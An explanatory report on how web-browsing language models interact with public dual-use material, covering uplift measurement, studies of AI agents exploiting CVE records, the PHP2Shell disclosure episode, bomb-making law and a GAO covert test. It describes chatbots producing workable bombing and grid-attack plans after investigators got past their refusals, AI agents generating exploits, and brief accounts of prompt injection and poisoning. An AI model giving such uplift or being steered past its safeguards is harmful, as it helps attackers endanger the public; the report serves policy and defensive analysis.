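# Web access for language models and harmful information that is already public

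## How a model reads the web, and which harmful material is public

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many now have web access, or browsing, which lets the model send search queries, open pages and use their text in its answer. Browsing helps people find train times and court rulings. It also gives them access to public material that could help somebody break into a computer, plan an attack or run a propaganda campaign.

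Much of that material is lawful to publish and exists for good reasons. A person can find it with a search engine, and a model may have learned some of it in training. The risk from letting a model open such a page therefore depends on how much browsing adds to what the model had already learned, and how much the model adds to what a person could find alone. Anyone who wants to limit the harm also has to work out which content a control would need to cover.

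### From query to answer

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides a model's use of the web into four stages. The model writes a query. A search tool, which is separate software, returns pages. Text from those pages enters the model's context, which is the text it can read when it answers. Then the model writes the answer. "Retrieval" usually refers to the two middle stages, in which software fetches a document from outside the model and gives it to the model to read.

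*Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, gives an example in which a user asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The model says it will search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". The search tool returns the Wikipedia article on Shannon, with its address, title, date of last update and content. That content goes into the context, and the model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, citing a short extract from the article. The usage record shows one search and 6,039 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A question that short takes up perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the input came from somewhere other than the user.

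In practice, the model first has to decide whether to search at all. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, current prices or facts that may have changed, and answers directly when the request concerns established facts, mathematics or basic coding. The model can also repeat the early stages, refining its searches as it reads the results. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions a model can take: running a search, opening a page, and looking for something within a page. Anthropic estimates that a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. According to OpenAI, a model often consults more pages than it cites, so an uncited page can shape an answer.

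The search tool can be an ordinary search engine. Microsoft runs its version through Bing, which anyone can use from a browser. Sometimes there is no query, because the user pastes in a link or a company has set up its assistant to read a fixed set of documents. Nawal and colleagues mainly study this arrangement. It matters for safety because refusing to write a harmful query offers no protection when the user or company supplies the address.

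Developers can place a control at any of the four stages, such as a list of sites the tool will not open, or a smaller model that labels queries, pages or answers as allowed or not. Some filters in the pipeline serve other purposes. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the search results before they reach the context. This is meant to save tokens, and the code keeps whatever is relevant to the request, so it may well keep harmful text if the request is harmful.

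### Learned in training, or read on the spot

A model's knowledge from training includes nothing published after a cut-off date. It may also be patchy, because the model keeps no collection of the documents it learned from and can get their contents wrong. But the developer chose the training text and can leave things out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts the exclusion of data about pathogens among the safeguards against biological misuse. It adds that many such safeguards have not been thoroughly tested, and that people can remove them from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

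Text in the context is as recent as the page it came from. If a software company discloses a flaw this morning, a browsing model can read the notice this afternoon. The text also keeps the page's exact wording, which matters much more for computer code than for a general explanation. The model's developer may not have seen the page beforehand, because the query and the search engine's ranking select it from a web that changes every hour.

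Filtering the training data therefore controls only one of the two ways dangerous knowledge can reach an answer. Unlike a search engine, a browsing model also has what it learned in training, and an answer that cites a web page may draw on both. A reader cannot tell from a harmful answer alone whether its content came from the page or from training. Retrieval can also affect a model's willingness to answer. Nawal and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less reliably when they had a relevant page in context.

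### What is out there

Six kinds of public material come up often in this debate. All are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate work and harm.

| Material | Who publishes it | Who legitimately needs it | What harm it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records: public entries describing known software flaws, each with a number (CVE records) | Software companies, security researchers, public databases | Administrators deciding what to repair first; makers of security tools | Finding a way into systems whose owners have not yet installed the repair |
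| Exploit code: programs that make use of a flaw | Security researchers and testing firms, often to prove that a flaw is real | People testing their own systems; programmers checking that a repair works | Breaking into systems without the skill to write the program oneself |
| Weapons and attack information | Governments, armed forces, courts, engineers, journalists, and sometimes extremists | Bomb-disposal and emergency services, operators of power grids, arms-control inspectors, historians | Planning an attack or choosing a target |
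| Sensitive biology papers | University and government laboratories, through journals and preprint servers | Vaccine and drug developers, disease-surveillance teams, biosafety officers | Producing or altering a dangerous pathogen or toxin |
| Propaganda, and research on it | Extremist groups and state-run outlets; the scholars, archivists and reporters who study them | Content moderators, counter-extremism workers, journalists, historians | Recruiting followers, imitating what works, passing propaganda off as news |
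| Research on persuasion | Psychologists, political scientists, marketing scholars | Public-health campaigns, charities, people who design fraud warnings | Fitting a scam or an influence campaign to its target |

The rows differ in ways that are hard to cover with a single policy. A vulnerability record loses much of its value to an attacker as owners repair their systems, while a biology paper does not become outdated in this way. Publishing the record is also part of the defence, because administrators cannot repair a flaw they have never heard of. Bengio and colleagues write that the methods cybersecurity defenders need also underpin attacks, and that broad restrictions on such tools risk slowing the defenders down. It is hard to find a page of persuasion research that is dangerous in itself.

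For propaganda, most of the added harm may come from producing new material. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a letter to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, that generative AI lets violent extremists produce large volumes of tailored propaganda and recruitment material at low cost. Existing propaganda gives them examples to copy.

Nawal and colleagues made a rough estimate of how much of the worst material an ordinary search can find. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse, and looked for matching pages through ordinary search engines. A model then scored each page by how completely it supplied the requested material. For 296 of the 320 requests (92.5%), they found at least one page with the top score.

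Eighty of the 320 requests are for copyrighted text, which is a different sort of harm. Even if all 24 failures were among the other 240 requests, the search still succeeded for 216 of them, or 90%. The researchers collected only English-language pages. A more serious limitation is that the score measured how fully a page answered the request, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work, so a page with detailed but useless instructions could score well. Human reviewers re-scored a sample of 300 pages and agreed reasonably closely with the model, but they used the same scale. The result is good evidence that pages which look like answers are easy to find, but much weaker evidence of how many would help a beginner.

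California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, excludes information from a model from its definition of "catastrophic risk" if the information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than such a model (California Legislature, 2025). New York's amended law has the same exclusion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

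Excluding public information makes sense when a model recites a public page, because the user learns nothing that the page would not have told them. The word "form" is harder to apply when a model reads twenty pages, discards the errors, fills the gaps and returns a plan that was not itself public, suited to one person's circumstances and built entirely from public facts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, a group mostly at Amazon) argues that a model may cut the time, skill and judgement that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Bengio and colleagues likewise accept that the information is already online and hold that models let novices find and understand it faster. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*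 (2026), an account of a covert test, reports plans assembled from existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. The quoted wording leaves open whether such a plan is "substantially similar" to the public sources it draws on.

### Pages that inform and pages that deceive

Letting a model read the web creates two different dangers, which people often confuse. A page can inform a user who means harm, or it can deceive the model or an innocent user who trusts the model's answer. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) lists advice on building weapons as harmful content, and separately mentions that people can trick AI systems into giving biased answers or disclosing private data. Nawal and colleagues distinguish the two dangers by whether anyone has tampered with the page, and their own experiments use genuine, unaltered pages. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides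 instructions in a page, hoping the model will follow them. In poisoning, an attacker plants or alters documents in the collection the search tool uses.

Web pages can contribute to harm through misuse or deception, and the remedies have little in common. In misuse, the wrongdoer is a user who learns something harmful from a page. The page's author may be a conscientious scientist, and the harm grows with the page's accuracy. In deception, the user is the victim of whoever wrote or altered the page. Checking a source's reputation is a sensible defence against deception but useless against misuse, since a peer-reviewed virology paper is about as reputable as a source can be. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages does nothing about a user who wants to know what the page contains. And a model that refuses every harmful request can still mislead someone whose request was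 innocent.

Public material that helps people do harm mostly does so by informing them. Propaganda is harder to classify because the same article can mislead a reader who asked an ordinary question about the news and serve as a template for someone who wants to write more propaganda.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure what retrieval adds by giving one model the same questions twice, once with web access and once without. This test is inexpensive and holds nearly everything else constant, but it has no human participants, so it doesn't show what people could find on their own. A model may go from failing a question to answering it perfectly because it opened a page that any user could have opened in a browser.

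To learn what the model does for a person, the researcher has to compare people who have a search engine with people who have a model. The gain is called uplift: how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the best alternative, usually a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

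Here "without it" still allows web search and other common tools. If 10% of people complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the model, *U* is 3. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If some people can complete the task with the model but nobody can without it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag by itself. They also want a third test condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

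The ratio is easy to read but can mislead. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a *U* of 5, while an increase from 40% to 80% gives a *U* of 2, though it produces ten times as many new successes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that a study should be able to detect, but such a study could miss the second increase. Studies should therefore report the absolute success rates alongside the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues also complain, more convincingly, that reports on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely show what the same testers could have done with ordinary web search.

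Gupta and colleagues divided people with a little scientific training into three groups. One group planned with a traditional search engine, another planned with a model from the start, and the third planned with the search engine and then revised its work with the model. Experts graded the results without knowing which group had produced them. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools in only one of the four domains, the radiological one. Without a search-engine group, a test can show that model-assisted plans are good, but not whether they are better than what people could produce with public tools.

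Uplift figures from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the word has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how several leading organisations use it differently. RAND, a research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for help that AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has used it for changes between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the measure should follow from an explicit account of the threat, including who is trying to do what.

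How much the information helps depends a good deal on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack expertise and practical ability, while organised groups can pool skills and put the same information to use. States gain less in relative terms because they already have more capability, although a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The same paper warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratory work.

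Participants can also shrink the measured gap between the groups with and without a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, notes that people who receive a model may forget that they can use the internet too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that people in the group without a model may use one secretly. When a study finds little or no uplift, it is therefore worth checking what the participants actually did.

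The remaining comparison sets a system with a filter against the same system without one. It requires counting both the harmful requests the filter stops and the legitimate requests it stops by mistake. The second count can be large for dual-use material, because an administrator and an intruder may want the same vulnerability record, and a filter that checks only the record cannot tell them apart. A high count of harmful requests stopped does not show how much harm the filter prevents, because a blocked user can go back to a search engine and loses only the uplift the model would have provided beyond it. A filter could be worth many mistaken refusals if that uplift is large, but if it is close to zero, even a filter that stops every harmful request protects hardly anyone and still gets in the administrator's way.

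## Vulnerability records and exploit code

Researchers can measure how much public text helps a model more easily for software flaws than for weapons or biology. They install the flawed software on an isolated machine, give the model the public description of the flaw, and see whether it breaks in.

### How a flaw becomes public

The person who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes this stage for PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles the reports, and a team member reads each one and tries to reproduce the fault before anyone gives a verdict. Those who know about a serious flaw often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maintainers write a fix.

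The maintainers then release the fix, or patch. If the software is open-source, anyone can read the changed lines of code and see where the mistake was. Around the same time, the flaw gets its CVE number. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers submit reports to MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE system, and puts the total at over 337,000 records by March 2026. A record typically has a short description, the affected versions, the type of mistake, and links to the fix and the software maker's notice. National databases build on these records. The largest, the US National Vulnerability Database, adds a severity score out of ten.

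Exploit code is sometimes published after a vulnerability record. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons, and that the public notices for about 49% of the 841 recent flaws studied contained none. Published exploit code varies widely in quality. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) writes that his colleagues at the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. AI-written fakes had become common for well-publicised flaws, and the usual reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code. A model that searches for exploit code will find the same fake and empty entries.

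If attackers begin to exploit a flaw, a government may add it to a list of exploited flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the US list.

Defenders can use everything that is published after the private report. Owners need access to the fix to install it. The CVE number gives a flaw a single name across scanning tools, supplier notices and hospital inventories. An administrator with hundreds of overdue fixes needs the severity score and the list of flaws under attack to decide which to install first. Exploit code is harder to justify, but VulnCheck's staff run it against machines built for the purpose and use the results to write rules that detect real attacks.

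Attackers benefit from the delay between a flaw's publication and its repair. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in cloud servers and Android phones. A kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and some take more than six months. Security researchers call a flaw in this period a one-day or n-day flaw. A zero-day flaw is one that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it.

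### Fifteen flaws and GPT-4

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could exploit one-day flaws without human help. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an agent, a model that works through a task in steps using software tools. It could search the web, open pages, run commands and write code. They set up 15 known flaws on isolated machines and gave the agent five attempts at each. The agent succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the public description, but on only one (7%) without it. Nine other models and two standard scanning tools exploited none of them.

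The drop from 13 to one is far too large to be luck, even with so few cases. The description also seems to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them, since without it the agent identified the correct flaw in five cases but could exploit only one. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of these when it had the description. Knowledge from training is an unlikely explanation for those nine, so the description must have made most of the difference.

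The 87% figure is much less reliable. The success rate per attempt was 40%. For 13 successes out of 15, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98%, and even that range assumes a random sample of flaws. Fang and colleagues left out closed-source software and any flaw they couldn't reproduce, which favours flaws that are easy to set up. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the paper's conclusions within days of the press coverage, noting that the set was small and consisted mostly of common types of web flaw.

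Web search also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because an agent that knows which flaw it is looking for can search for more about it and may find someone else's exploit code. The experiment measures the combined value of the description and whatever it helped the agent find, so it cannot separate their contributions.

### Larger tests with newer models

Ullah and colleagues tested a system that splits the work of writing an exploit among several agents, which check one another's results. They ran it on 841 flaws in open-source software, all published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cut-off of the two OpenAI models they used. The system produced a working exploit for 428 flaws (51%) in up to three attempts. This result depended heavily on the software around the models. A single agent given the whole job and the same tools failed on all 15 flaws in a smaller test,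 which the full system passed.

Pu and colleagues gave their agent less information and a harder target. It received only the kernel's code and the fix for each of 100 Linux kernel flaws, and it had no internet access. Kernel flaws had seemed out of reach for language models. In the semi-final of a US government contest for automated security systems, only one team solved the kernel challenge, and the organisers left such challenges out of the final. Running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run and 64 after repeated runs, where reproducing a flaw means using it to crash the kernel. An attacker has to be able to do that before building a full exploit, but a crash alone does not let the attacker break in.

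Other tests have given very different rates. *FORGE* (2026) cites a best result of 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications, and 77% on a selected set of flaws in small JavaScript packages. The type of software explains much of the spread. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested 20 agents, ran the best three on 80 real flaws, and found that these handled simple code libraries well but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. Ullah and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with success on 73% of flaws in libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. A single figure for how often models can exploit a CVE record therefore depends mostly on which records the researchers chose.

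The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so the rates are better read as a minimum. Refusals also lower some of the rates. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* notes that safety training often leads models to decline, so they attempt fewer exploits.

The cost has stayed at a few dollars while the targets have become more numerous and much harder. Fang and colleagues paid $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per success. Pu and colleagues paid about $4 per attempt, or roughly $7 per success, and an average attempt took 19 minutes. Ullah and colleagues report $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, as it seems to, each working exploit cost a little over $5.

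It is unclear how much cheaper the agent is than human labour. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25. Ullah and colleagues mention an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw. The agent is about three times cheaper than a person if the first figure is closer, and many times cheaper if the second is.

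### Which public documents matter

Ullah and colleagues also ran a small test of how much public text adds. They took 15 flaws that their system could reliably exploit with full information and removed some of the documents. The system succeeded on 11 without the software maker's notice and any exploit code in it, and on ten without the fix. It still exploited nine of the 15 with only the program's source code and the CVE description, which is a sentence or two long. The differences between 11, ten and nine mean little in so small a set, and the researchers had deliberately picked easy flaws.

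Published exploit code may matter less than its reputation suggests. Ullah and colleagues report that 231 of their 428 successes involved flaws with no public exploit code. Since about 49% of all the flaws they tried lacked it, the system would have succeeded more often without exploit code (56%) than with it (46%). But their breakdown of the 25 most common types of flaw shows the opposite, with success rates of 56% with exploit code and 43% without. These figures are hard to reconcile, but in both sets the system often succeeded without exploit code.

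None of these experiments tested the same agent on the same flaws with and without web access, and none compared people using an agent with people using a search engine. The kernel agent did well offline, but only because the researchers had already given it the fix. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to notice that a fix exists, fetch it and find the matching version of the software. A browsing model can do that on the day of publication, but so can a person, since all of it is public. The uplift would therefore have to come mainly from the analysis that follows.

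### What attackers did in 2026

The number of newly recorded flaws rose sharply in 2026, and if a working exploit costs a few dollars, attacks on known flaws should have risen sharply too. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in mid-November that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new records since January, over twice the total for 2025, and that the firm credits AI with helping researchers find most of them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives another count of 97,664, against 48,150 for 2025. Both counts exceed the projection of 96,000 for the whole year that CISA had passed on in September.

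AI is not the only cause of the growth. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, attributes part of it to a change in the CVE system that lets more organisations issue CVE numbers. Submissions to the US national vulnerability database also more than tripled between 2020 and 2025.

Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to a VulnCheck figure cited by Cornelißen, who says it has remained stable. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought that AI was, for the moment, helping people find flaws more than helping them attack.

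The danger may have grown even though the percentage held steady. If the total number of published flaws doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from roughly 670 to 1,400 on these figures. Flaws published in October have also had little time to attract attackers. And many of the new records may describe obscure software that nobody would bother to attack, so the share could stay flat while the danger to important systems grew.

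Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a much narrower count. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on the findings, that 141 flaws were both new and under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google's analysts attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in a company's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

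The analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a product, read the notices and adapt published exploit code. The timing is consistent with this, but even before language models existed, skilled people could attack within four days.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from November, describes two attacks in which public material played very different roles. In June an attacker set several AI agents to collect new techniques from published security research, test them against security products and report what worked. This is close to the misuse people worry about with browsing models. But in February a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. GAO's account of that attack mentions no new flaw or exploit code. GAO also notes that there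 are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, which is one reason the laboratory rates are hard to connect with these events.

### The PHP emergency

The PHP emergency of October 2026 strained the disclosure process at nearly every stage. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, one of the two flaws dated back to an outside audit in 2024. The security team could not agree on a repair because the options risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The work stalled for months because nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw.

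In early August 2026, a security firm working with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an exploit. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes about ten weeks of secrecy while a working group prepared changes to some 200 files. On October 20, the CVE numbers began to appear on forums with a severity score of 10, although the true score was 9.2. The firm then accidentally published a video of the exploit working. The next morning, the software company Chainguard released files containing the fix, ahead of the agreed time.

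The PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development, accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo, as Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and called the decision wrong. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That attempt makes the company's fear more reasonable than Barnes allowed, though it doesn't prove that attackers had a working exploit.

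The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced four patched versions on October 21 and told users to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) described the feared wave of break-ins as "largely averted".

People have drawn opposite lessons from the lack of mass attacks. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security profession overreacted. Mass attacks would have been absent if the danger had been small or if the rush to update had worked, so their absence cannot settle whether the profession overreacted.

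### Would slower or thinner disclosure help?

Pearlman argues that releasing a fix now starts a race, because AI helps attackers work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Software makers could therefore wait longer before publishing anything, or publish records that tell users little more than which version to install.

There is a case for publishing less detail in vulnerability records. GPT-4's success rate fell sharply without the description, and Ullah and colleagues' system no longer succeeded on six of its 15 easy cases when it had only the description. Even a short delay has some value when the first attackers arrive within four days.

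For open-source software, the fix is among the most revealing documents about a flaw, and nobody can give it to every user while keeping it from attackers. Pu and colleagues' agent needed only the fix to reproduce more than half of the kernel flaws it was tested on. Removing detail from vulnerability records would leave the fix public but deprive administrators of a plain explanation, and they have less time and often less expertise than attackers. Makers of closed-source software can hide more, but they still have to ship the repaired product, and attackers can compare it with the old version.

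Waiting longer to disclose a flaw carries a different risk, because someone else may find it during the embargo, when users don't know to protect themselves. Embargoed details also leak. The PHP embargo held for ten weeks and then broke down in two days, so many administrators heard of a catastrophic flaw before they could install the fix. Experts who advised the GAO complained that defenders already share too little data, and the agency lists better sharing of threat information among its policy options.

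On this evidence, less detailed vulnerability records would hurt defenders more than attackers, at least for open-source software. The evidence is weaker for closed-source products, which these experiments mostly left out. Delaying exploit code is easier to justify than delaying the record. The Google reward programme that supplied Pu and colleagues' 100 flaws already publishes many exploits only after a grace period. Defenders who need them sooner could get them privately, much as some AI developers reserve their strongest security models for vetted users. The delay would probably bring only a modest benefit, because Ullah and colleagues' system often succeeded without public exploit code.

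### When models find flaws themselves

People who argue over disclosure assume that attackers start from public vulnerability records. That was reasonable in 2024, since GPT-4 could exploit only one flaw in 15 without those records. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues then showed in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that agents working in teams could exploit real flaws that nobody had described to them. *FORGE* cites a weaker result, in which the best models found and repaired only a fraction of 22 new flaws.

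Developments in 2026 have made that result out of date. According to VulnCheck, AI helped find most of the year's new flaws. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first time the company had seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

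Well-equipped attackers are no longer limited by the public record in the way that GPT-4 was, but it is still the easiest way to find a flaw to exploit. Reading a record takes little effort, the flaw is certain to exist, and many machines remain vulnerable because repairs spread slowly. Going by Google's figures, most attackers still seem to take this route. Keeping a browsing model away from CVE records would make it somewhat less useful to attackers and much less useful to administrators.

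As models get better at finding software flaws, the case for keeping those flaws secret also weakens. An embargo protects users only until someone else finds the flaw, and each improvement in the models shortens the time the software's maker can count on before that happens.

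## Bomb-making and attack information: the US government's covert test

No patch makes bomb-making instructions obsolete, and people could buy them in print long before the web existed. The legal argument over publishing them also predates chatbots. It already involved the question of whether information that anyone can find becomes more dangerous when somebody gives it to a particular person, which matters for browsing models too.

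### Public instructions and the law

In 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered the US Attorney General to study public material on how to make bombs and other weapons. The order covered any medium, including print, electronic text and film, according to CCIPS, the Justice Department's computer crime section. The department's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available on the internet and elsewhere, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts. Law enforcement expected this material to keep playing a significant role in terrorism, according to a summary in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council.

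The Department of Justice wrote that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would put "substantial constraints" on any attempt to outlaw bomb-making instructions indiscriminately. It distinguished the general publication of lawfully obtained information from speech that helps another person commit a crime. A chemistry textbook counts as general publication, but someone who explains the same chemistry to a friend, knowing that the friend plans to bomb a building, is aiding a crime, even if the information is also available in a library.

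Prosecutors could already charge people with conspiracy or solicitation, but some cases fell outside those laws. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a new offence that would have applied to anyone who taught bomb-making knowing that the materials would likely be used in a federal crime. Congress passed a narrower version in 1999. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the offender must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. The difference matters to publishers because someone who publishes instructions for a million readers may well expect a few to misuse them, but doesn't know any particular reader's plans.

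British law goes further for both publishers and readers. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who distributes a terrorist publication can be guilty even if they were only reckless about whether it would encourage or assist terrorism. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 the offence has included viewing it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the reader planned an attack, but a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the offence does not cover everyday information, such as a street map, that a terrorist might happen to find useful.

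American and British legislators wrote these laws with human publishers and readers in mind. A chatbot answers one person at a time, sometimes after that person has explained what the answer is for, which looks more like coaching than publishing. But the American offence depends on what someone intends or knows, and usually nobody at the company is aware of the conversation. In Britain, a user who saves a chatbot's bomb-making instructions may be breaking the law, whatever the company's legal position. A plan for an attack can also draw on street maps, opening hours and other everyday facts that the law does not restrict.

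### Four chatbots, two scenarios

GAO tested how much of this kind of help commercial chatbots would give after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could use them for malicious purposes. Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users. The developers did not know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

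After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It selected the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test once with each chatbot. The published results identify the chatbots only by letter, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan.

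Each of the four produced a plan in under 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a specific location, and three suggested a time. Both bombing plans also contained advice on avoiding police attention, according to ABC News, and the chatbots in the grid scenario produced a map and an image to help the user picture the attack. A web page would not normally suggest a specific location and time, because its author doesn't know the reader's city or schedule.

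GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. This is a much better check than the model-assigned scores behind the HarmBench figures.

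The test still does not show that a beginner could carry out the attack. The investigators and experts had to work out which parts of the plans they could safely validate, so some parts presumably went untested. An expert reading a plan also fills its gaps without noticing, which a beginner cannot do. FedScoop quotes the agency as concluding that the investigators could have done grave harm if they had been malicious and had "carried out the plans". Carrying out the plans includes most of the practical work: obtaining materials, building something that functions and not getting caught.

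Four plans from four attempts is a striking result, but the sample is tiny. Even if the attempts were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 40% to 100%. Each chatbot was tried only once, so the interval for any single chatbot starts at about 3%. Even a low success rate would still be a concern, because a real attacker can try again.

### A hundred refusals

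The safeguards of all four chatbots reacted to the investigators. GAO mentions refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but its table of results combines them in a single row. A user can rephrase a refused request within seconds, while a suspension at least forces the user to open another account. The investigators got past the safeguards in every case, using techniques that GAO describes as common.

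According to FedScoop, Walsh said the agency had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with representatives of one company. The representatives said that a third of the prompts had drawn benign answers, a third refusals, and the rest redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh described this as "almost showing off their safeguards", but said the safeguards had not worked, because the investigators got the information they were after.

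Taken literally, the three thirds account for all the answers and include no harmful ones, yet the investigators came away with a workable attack plan. The fractions may be rough. If 3% of the answers were harmful, that would be about ten answers, which could be enough for a plan. The plan may also have come partly from answers that were harmless individually. A better classifier, or labelling model, could catch ten plainly harmful answers. But if the plan came from harmless ones, a classifier that checks each answer separately would pass them all, and the company would need to judge the conversation as a whole.

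Walsh thinks current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question. He is probably right about a single question, since a bomb disposal trainee and a bomber may ask the same thing in the same words. But few people with an innocent purpose would persist through about a hundred refusals, so a company could treat that pattern as a warning even where it cannot judge any one request. A patient attacker could spread the work over several accounts or several companies' products, which would make the pattern harder to spot but also slow the work.

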